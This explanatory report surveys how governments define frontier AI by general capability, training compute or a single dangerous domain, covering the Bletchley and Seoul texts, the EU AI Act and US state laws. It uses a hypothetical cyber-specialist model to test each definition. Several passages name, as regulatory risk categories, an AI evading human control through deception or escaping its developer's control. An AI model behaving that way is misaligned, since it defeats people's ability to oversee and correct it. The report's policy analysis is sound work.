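# How governments define frontier AI models, by general capability and by capability in one domain

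## What a definition of frontier AI has to settle

"Frontier AI" means the most capable artificial intelligence models of the time. Governments use the term to single out a small group of models for special treatment. They warn businesses about these models, test them before release, impose duties on the companies that build them and sometimes restrict who may have them. To do any of this, a government first has to decide which models count as frontier AI. Governments have based that decision on how well a model performs across many kinds of task, how much computing power went into training it, or what it can do in a dangerous field such as cyber attack.

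Nobody can enforce a rule, or comply with it, without a way to tell whether a product falls under it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. A company that is unsure may spend money on duties it does not have, or break the rule without knowing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group campaigning for US federal legislation, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

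### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and operating a computer, whereas a specialised model has one function. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "model" only for the trained parameters and the architecture, or layout of the network, and "system" for the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A system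 often also includes a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to work in steps.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform while training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation, such as a multiplication. Legislators have set thresholds at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and at ten times that figure, 10^26, in three US states. They use training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. That link is weakening, however. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing power when the model is used.

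A capability is something a model can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a program. Testers cannot identify capabilities by reading a model's weights, so they infer them from performance, often on a benchmark, which is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks meant to represent real use. A good score is evidence that the model has the capability, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the result depends on how skilfully the tester instructs the model and on the tools it has. For this reason, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called it particularly hard to make sure that a capability is absent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, similarly says that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Good scores can also mislead,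 since a model may do well on difficult benchmarks and still fail at some basic tasks.

### Five choices and an invented model

Lantern is a hypothetical model that a company of forty people trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It writes mediocre essays and makes mistakes in law and chemistry that the leading models stopped making two years ago. But it is better than any other model at finding exploitable flaws in widely used software.

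Lantern is an extreme case, but not an absurd one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which broadly favours such thresholds, accepts that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 as a far smaller version of o1, is a mild precedent. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

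A definition of frontier AI has to settle five things: what it classifies, what to measure, where the threshold is, who decides, and what follows for a model that crosses the threshold.

A definition may classify the model, the system around it or the company. Suppose Lantern finds few flaws in code that a user shows it, but many when a harness lets it run the code, read the errors and try again. If the law classifies the bare model, a test without the harness may leave Lantern outside the definition. If the law classifies systems, a customer who builds the harness may turn an unregulated model into a regulated system. The law gives little guidance on the boundary. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records and reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and found the line between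 the two often ambiguous. Courts have still had to draw it. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene materials, it faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had drawn out the behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the boundary by classifying companies instead of models. Capability now comes from harnesses and from computing power at the time of use as well as from training, so they suggest that rules should apply to any developer above a certain threshold, such as annual spending on AI research and development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that advised the state's governor, gives reasons to doubt company-level tests, at least customary ones such as head count. Small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did,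 while a very large company in another industry could be covered merely for trying AI out. A threshold of AI spending would mostly exclude that large company, but it would also miss the forty people who made Lantern.

A definition has to settle what to measure. LawAI describes training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Measurement gets harder with each step towards risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but testing capability requires a finished model, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body of the leading developers, similarly describes capability thresholds as more directly linked to hazards than compute is, but notes that on their own they may miss how people will use a system after release.

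Whether Lantern counts as frontier AI depends on the definition. Under a general-capability definition, which compares a model with the best models across many kinds of task, Lantern is far from the frontier. A compute-based definition also excludes it, because its 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half of the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. A cyber-specific definition includes it, but only if somebody runs the test. This is a drawback of defining frontier AI by one domain, because officials have to test models that look unremarkable or they will miss the ones the definition is meant to cover. The results reverse for a model that leads on general tests but is poor at finding flaws.

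Some definitions mix the measures. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Frontier Model Forum's own definition, which covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, judged on "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". Because either measure is enough, Lantern might qualify after all.

Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, because most risks vary continuously. A fixed threshold provides certainty but becomes outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and LawAI judges that the controls were "ineffective at best" for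 several years. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, expects fixed compute thresholds to become outdated in a similar way. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the US government first used that threshold in 2023, but she cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that over 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030.

A moving line depends on the other models available at the time, as the Forum's twelve-month rule does. It keeps the group small without changes to the law, but a model can leave the category because competitors have overtaken it, even though it can do as much harm as before. If ten other models became better than Lantern at finding flaws, a test relative to the best would eventually drop Lantern, while a fixed level of cyber performance would keep it and add the ten. LawAI also discusses a line that moves with the regulator's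 knowledge. US chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new and forbids its manufacture without a licence. A comparable rule for AI would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once officials understood their risks.

The choice of who decides which models count as frontier AI depends partly on speed. A number in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency has more expertise and can revise its rules sooner, though the American procedure of publishing a draft and answering comments still takes from several months to several years. Leaving the decision to developers is faster still, but riskier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites New York's experience with an earlier AI rule and warns of "widespread null compliance" when each company determines for itself whether a policy applies to it. Outsiders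 can check some measures more easily than others. A second laboratory can repeat a capability test, but verifying a claim about compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Secrecy prevents most of these checks, as with the US category of "covered frontier model", which dates from June 2026 and is based on a classified threshold of cyber capability.

The consequences of a definition should guide the other choices in it. If the aim is to discourage misuse of a dangerous ability, the California report recommends sorting models by their results on tests of that ability. If the aim is to spare start-ups, head count or revenue may be enough. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* similarly treats a technically correct definition as less pressing than a policy that captures the most concerning capabilities without hampering development. The timing of classification also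 limits which duties are useful. A duty about the choice of training data is of little use if a model enters the category only after the finished product is tested. For Lantern, a cyber-specific definition could support safeguards before release or limits on access, but hardly any duty about training.

### A description and a legal test

Some government documents need a more exact definition of frontier AI than others. A cyber agency can describe frontier models loosely when it tells companies to repair their software faster because those models find flaws quickly. That advice is sound even if a reader misjudges whether a particular model counts as frontier. But if a company can be fined or have a release blocked under the definition, the wording has to work as a legal test, so two competent people who apply it to the same model should arrive at the same answer.

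Ordinary adjectives rarely settle what a definition covers. LawAI cites an American energy statute that covers "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted this to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 under a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abolished that doctrine, so an agency's interpretation of "highly capable" in a statute would now be harder to defend in court, unless the legislature had expressly given the agency the task of defining the term.

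According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a legal definition should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, able to accommodate technical progress, and no broader or narrower than the regulation's purpose requires. These requirements can conflict, since a compute threshold is precise and easy to apply but doesn't cover Lantern. Defining the models as "dangerous" would fit the purpose much better but give a court little guidance on which models qualify.

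### How the term entered policy

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, helped bring the term "frontier AI" into policy from research. It defined frontier models as foundation models (models with broad training data and many possible uses) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of these capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyber attacks and evading human control through deception.

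Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the safeguards they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. They excluded narrow models, such as one that only searches for toxic compounds, and thought more targeted rules would suit those. Their definition does include broad models that are severely dangerous in one narrow field, so Lantern is a frontier model if its skill at finding flaws is great enough to threaten public safety.

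The paper called its own wording too imprecise for regulation, but found none of the more exact alternatives fully satisfying. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities beyond those of existing models. The danger-based wording requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, whereas a comparison with existing models does not.

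Governments mostly adopted a general-capability wording. The British government's 2023 definition covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit used nearly the same words. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which sorts current definitions into relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute, notes that the frontier moves under the capability-based approach. Governments still focused on frontier models because of severe risk, but a model no longer had to pose such a risk to count as one, and a model like Lantern fell outside the category.

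## Defining the frontier by general capability

The British government wrote the best-known definition of frontier AI by general capability for the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

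A frontier model therefore has to handle a wide variety of tasks and at least match the leading models. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, gives the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its main examples. It leaves out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither can perform as wide a variety of tasks. It also notes that frontier AI might one day use something other than language models. The definition allows for this because it doesn't specify an architecture or an amount of computing power.

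The comparison is harder to apply. "Match" could mean an equal score or a close one, and the wording does not specify whether a model must match the leaders in all capabilities, in most, or on average. "Today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to October 2023, the standard stays at the level of that month's models, and almost every large model since then is frontier AI. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, the standard rises with each better model. The government apparently meant a moving standard, because it announced further work to identify "where the frontier of AI development currently is" and where it might go next. Officials evidently did not expect the definition alone to locate the frontier. The ambiguity did little harm at the time, because the definition only had to set the agenda for a two-day meeting of about 100 people.

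### Why the definition names no danger

The summit focused on misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of human control over advanced systems. The government defined frontier AI by general capability, rather than by the abilities behind those risks, because it considered the abilities of the next models very difficult to predict, sometimes even for the people building them.

According to the discussion paper, developers can forecast fairly well how much a model's average performance will improve with more computing power and data, but they are much worse at forecasting which particular abilities it will gain. Several models had abilities that surprised their developers, and users often discovered these abilities after release. In some experiments an ability seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, although researchers dispute how to interpret those results.

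Testing before release only partly solves the problem, because users can cheaply improve a model later with new tools or a little extra training. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) add that models can connect to other systems in so many ways that the outcomes are hard to predict, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after an open release. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the think tank CSIS, lists unexpected capabilities at the frontier among the four main kinds of risk that participants discussed.

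Suppose a government in 2023 had listed only cyber attack and biology as domains of concern, and a new model turned out to be extraordinarily good at manipulating people. The government would have had to amend its list before it could act. A general-capability definition would already cover the model, and testers might already have access to it when the ability was discovered.

This argument is strongest for a model that goes beyond anything experts have tested. It is weaker for one that only matches a leading model they have studied for a year, so "match or exceed" covers more than the argument supports. The argument also depends on danger arising mainly in broad models, but the government acknowledged in its introduction to the summit that nobody can know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be". It therefore put some narrow systems on the summit's agenda, without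 calling them frontier AI.

### The Bletchley and Seoul texts

Before the summit, critics were calling for a scope wider than frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), widened the scope slightly. In it, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union kept most of the British wording but added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern.

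The insertion puts two different tests into one sentence. A general-purpose model counts as frontier if it is as capable as the best models, whatever it is good at, while a narrow model counts only if it could do harm. The phrase "match or exceed" seems to apply to both, although a narrow model can equal the leading models only in its own speciality.

Lantern, the hypothetical model that excels at finding software flaws and is mediocre at everything else, meets neither of these tests. It is too weak on most tasks to match the leading models, and it isn't narrow, because it also writes essays and answers questions about law and chemistry. The discussion paper's diagram of the summit's scope includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities but excludes "sub-frontier foundation models". Lantern is one of these, so it is outside the summit's scope.

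The Declaration imposed no duties on developers, so this gap had no practical effect. The definition began to have consequences six months later, when 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit. The text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), again covers only general-purpose AI, not narrow systems. It also drops the word "today's", which removes one ambiguity, and extends the definition from models to "models or systems", so a weaker model inside a very good harness could qualify.

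The signatories promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risk below those thresholds. They can base a threshold on capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. Companies therefore use general capability to identify which models they have to assess, then use more specific tests to determine what they must do about them.

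Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a risk threshold, but there is no such requirement for deciding whether a model is frontier AI. The text also doesn't appoint anyone to decide, so in practice each company judges for itself. Because the duties cover only frontier AI, a signatory whose best model clearly trails the leaders has, on a literal reading, promised nothing about that model. Some signatories are more likely to be in this position now that more organisations have joined, as they had by February 2025 according to the official page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

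### What the British government uses now

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models, also chooses models mainly by general capability and then tests them for particular dangers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute primarily evaluates general-purpose language models that "represent the frontier of AI capability" and are most likely to end up in high-stakes uses. It also tests some open models where relevant. The tests cover subjects including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence over people.

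Testers do not need an exact boundary. When they are unsure whether a model counts as frontier, they can test it anyway if the company agrees, but they have no power to require testing.

Official language has become looser since 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers to "the most advanced AI systems" and "leading AI models" without a rule for identifying either. These phrases keep the idea of the 2023 definition but drop its two conditions. Usage is also loose outside government, where the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* found that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. The difference matters when writing a rule, because many foundation models are far from the frontier.

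No British statute contains the definition, although successive governments have talked about legislating. In early 2024, the Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out the case for binding requirements on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI models". Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

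The government has moved faster on incidents. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

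Commentators writing in opinion pieces disagree about how much power the new clause gives the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, expects very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers the clause too weak because it lets the government gather information only after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of such an incident, the minister said he might have to answer her in writing.

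On both accounts, the clause avoids having to define the frontier because it depends on an incident or a supplier's role. The Bill could therefore cover a mediocre model in a power station but miss the world's best model if no essential service uses it. The Bill does not fulfil Labour's promise to legislate on the most powerful models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) confirms that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from the Institute, that could pause risky training and prohibit deployment (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The report's summary distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by the many purposes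 it can serve. This is still a general-capability description, and a regulator with the power to stop a company's training run would need a more exact definition.

Smith says Britain has reason to be careful about which models it defines as frontier, because it has no domestic developer of leading general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures suggest that companies sometimes hold products back from smaller markets, though they don't measure the effects of a new British law.

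In evidence to MPs on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he set up a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute. Cooperation with the Institute therefore remained voluntary.

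### A worked example

To turn "match or exceed" into a legal test, a government would need a measure of general capability and a margin. One candidate measure is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

A plain average would be misleading, because developers run different tests on different models and a model could look good by taking only the easy ones. Epoch instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected result, as a share of full marks, is roughly

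1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is larger for benchmarks that separate strong and weak models more sharply. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a more capable one should score higher. Epoch then chooses a convenient scale for the results by giving fixed values to two reference models.

As an illustration, suppose a law counted a model as frontier AI if its ECI score was within 5 points of the highest score. No government has such a rule. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167, so the threshold would be 162. GPT-5.5 Pro would fall outside the category with the 161.3 it scores in one Epoch table. A later Epoch page puts it at about 162, right at the threshold. OpenAI's legal duties could therefore change because Epoch revised an estimate, even though the model stayed the same.

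GPT-5 led in August 2025 with a score of 150.0. Thirteen months later it is 17 points behind Astra and far outside the category. If the best score rose evenly, it rose by about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, a model that ties for first place drops out in just under four months unless its developer improves it. Keeping such a model in the category for two years would take a margin of about 31 points, which would currently define every general-purpose model above 136 as "frontier", including models well below GPT-5.

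The index has the unit that the British wording lacks, but the choice of margin is still political, since there is no statistical reason to prefer 5 points to 10. The index also needs test results, so a developer could try to avoid the category by publishing few of them or making little effort to score well. The regulator would have to run the tests itself or supervise them. It would also have to decide whether an unreleased model can set the standard. Counting one that was much better than the rest could push every public model out of the category, and most outsiders could not check its score.

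Some of these problems have simple remedies. A model could enter the category when it scores within 5 points of the best model and leave only when it falls more than 8 points behind, so small revisions would rarely change its status. Or the regulator could classify each model once, by its score at release. GPT-5 would then remain frontier AI permanently, but so would every other former leader, and the category would grow until someone removed the models that no longer needed attention.

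### Old models and specialists

Whether models should leave the frontier category once others surpass them depends on the category's purpose. If the purpose is to examine unfamiliar models before their dangers are known, it is reasonable to release GPT-5 from the rules after a year, because testers have had time to study it and their effort is better spent on Astra. But if the purpose is to prevent theft or misuse, GPT-5 should stay in the category, because Astra's arrival does not make GPT-5 safer. Inexpensive improvements since its release may even have made it more dangerous.

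Defenders of a moving line can reply that the danger of an old model depends partly on which models everyone else has. Woollacott reports that two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. An older model is less of a threat once better ones have helped fix the flaws it could exploit. This is a fair point about cyber attacks, but it only holds where somebody can install the fixes, as the Commons committee points out. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people from them.

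Specialist models may never count as frontier models under a definition based on general capability. For example, a simpler index might take the plain average of twenty benchmarks. If Lantern beats the best model by 30 points on the one cyber benchmark and trails it by 20 on each of the other nineteen, its average is 17.5 points lower. Its lead in cyber attack adds only 1.5 points to its average, and adding more benchmarks to make the index more representative would reduce that effect further.

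The usual reply is that abilities tend to improve together. The British discussion paper reports a strong correlation between how well a model predicts text, the task it trains on, and how well it performs many other tasks. If this holds, a model that leads in cyber attack will usually be near the top in general capability, and cases like Lantern will be rare. But the same paper warns that performance on specific tasks is much harder to predict than the average. The government used that unpredictability to justify a general definition, so it can't also assume that a general score is enough to identify every dangerous model. A general-capability rule needs a separate way to find specialists, such as an extension of the Bletchley provision for narrow AI to cover broad models with one dangerous strength.

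The rule is also limited because developers must sometimes apply it before a model is finished. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, so they have to guess whether the finished model will match the best models. For a large project they can often guess well, because average performance improves fairly predictably with computing power and data. The EU's AI Act, which uses the comparable phrase "high-impact capabilities", lets regulators presume that a model has such capabilities based on the amount of computing power used to train it.

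## Using training compute in place of capability

A law based on training compute doesn't require benchmarks, an index or agreement on what it means to match the best models. Its duties can start before a model is finished and ready to test. Compute is a single number, and nobody can lower it by testing a model half-heartedly. Computing power is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. The disadvantage is that compute is only a proxy for capability.

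### Counting the operations

For language models, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

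Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is roughly this size.

Many newer models use only part of the network for each token, and the formula counts only the active parameters. A model that activates 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. It trains on twice as much data as the 400-billion-parameter model and could well be better at many tasks.

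Developers have to keep counting compute after the main training run, because both EU and US rules include later training. Suppose a model's main run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, adds another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the model crosses the EU threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days, perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both methods are easy for the developer, but outsiders usually have to guess because many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training runs.

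### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act starts from capability and uses training compute as evidence of it. Under Article 3, in the annotated copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those recorded in the leading general-purpose models. This is almost the same as the British wording of 2023, and under both definitions the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

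According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

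According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. The Commission expects this group to change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. Compute alone no longer identifies the group. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and a model like the 400-billion-parameter one, which was near the frontier in 2024, is now far behind it.

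Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notification can come months before release. When notifying, the developer may also argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, the developer of an ageing 400-billion-parameter model could submit benchmark results far below those of current leaders.

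The Commission can also add a model under the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that this reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

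It is unclear whether this power covers Lantern, the hypothetical specialist in software flaws. Its 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute does not rule it out, but its capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its capabilities as a whole are not, so the Commission would have to argue that the ability to find flaws in widely used software gives it an equivalent impact. That argument might succeed, but the Annex does not mention cyber attacks or any other dangerous field, and a company of forty people may have few business users.

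Article 55 sets out extra duties for developers of models in the category. They must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to provide documentation and have a copyright policy.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The working paper for the public consultation had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's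 *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission therefore raised the lower threshold tenfold in about three months. The 10^25 threshold is harder to change because it is in the Act, so the Commission needs a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, describes the 10^25 figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

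Developers must count all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The guidelines are more lenient towards companies that modify someone else's model, which take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used just 10^23 FLOP to make that model expert at breaking into networks would stay well below the limit, although it might have increased the danger far more than the original developer did.

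### Where cyber attack enters EU law

A model's skill at cyber attack does not affect its classification, but it matters at the next stage, in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, including the duties in Article 55.

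The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks for a model with systemic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They then define risk levels based on capabilities, and decide which levels are acceptable and what safeguards each requires.

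Like the Seoul commitments, EU law uses general capability to select models and then requires tests in named domains. This should catch a leading general model that turns out to be good at hacking, but it can miss a specialist model under the threshold. Unless the Commission designates Lantern, nobody has to run the cyber test on which it would do unusually well.

### Laws in three US states and South Korea

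California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Their laws differ more in what they require and in who can change the definition.

| Law | Compute threshold | Size of company | Main duties | Date | Revising the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state department |
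| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Similar, but 72 hours to report incidents; large developers file ownership details | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Legislature; the state can make implementing rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Similar to New York's, plus independent audits of large developers | Legislature passed it in spring 2026 | Legislature |
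| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | None for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 | Government, by decree |

The state laws set two levels of obligations. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. It must publish a report when it releases such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

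A revenue test protects a small company from paperwork it can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of an AI laboratory's resources. Investors sometimes give a new laboratory billions of dollars before it has anything to sell. Even if such a laboratory trained the world's most capable model, it would have only the lighter duties in California, while an established company with a weaker model above the compute threshold would have the full set.

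In California's law, too, dangerous domains matter only after a model has been classified as frontier. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. But the law defines "frontier model" by training compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not covered, however much it could help an attacker.

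The state laws also lack the EU's procedures for correcting mistakes. A developer can't get a model exempted by proving that it is weak, and officials can't extend the law to a dangerous model that is under the threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend a better definition each year from 2027, but it takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

South Korea's system is more flexible. Its Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds two criteria that require judgement: the system must use the most advanced technology and be capable of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A weak model above the threshold can therefore fall outside the category, but the decree has no way to include a strong model below it. The maximum fine is low, at 30 million won (about $20,000).

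Other states have considered the same approach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft that would have adopted much of the state approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But it counts a company as a frontier developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $50 million, and as a large frontier developer only above $500 million, so a laboratory with rich investors but no sales would have no duties as a frontier developer.

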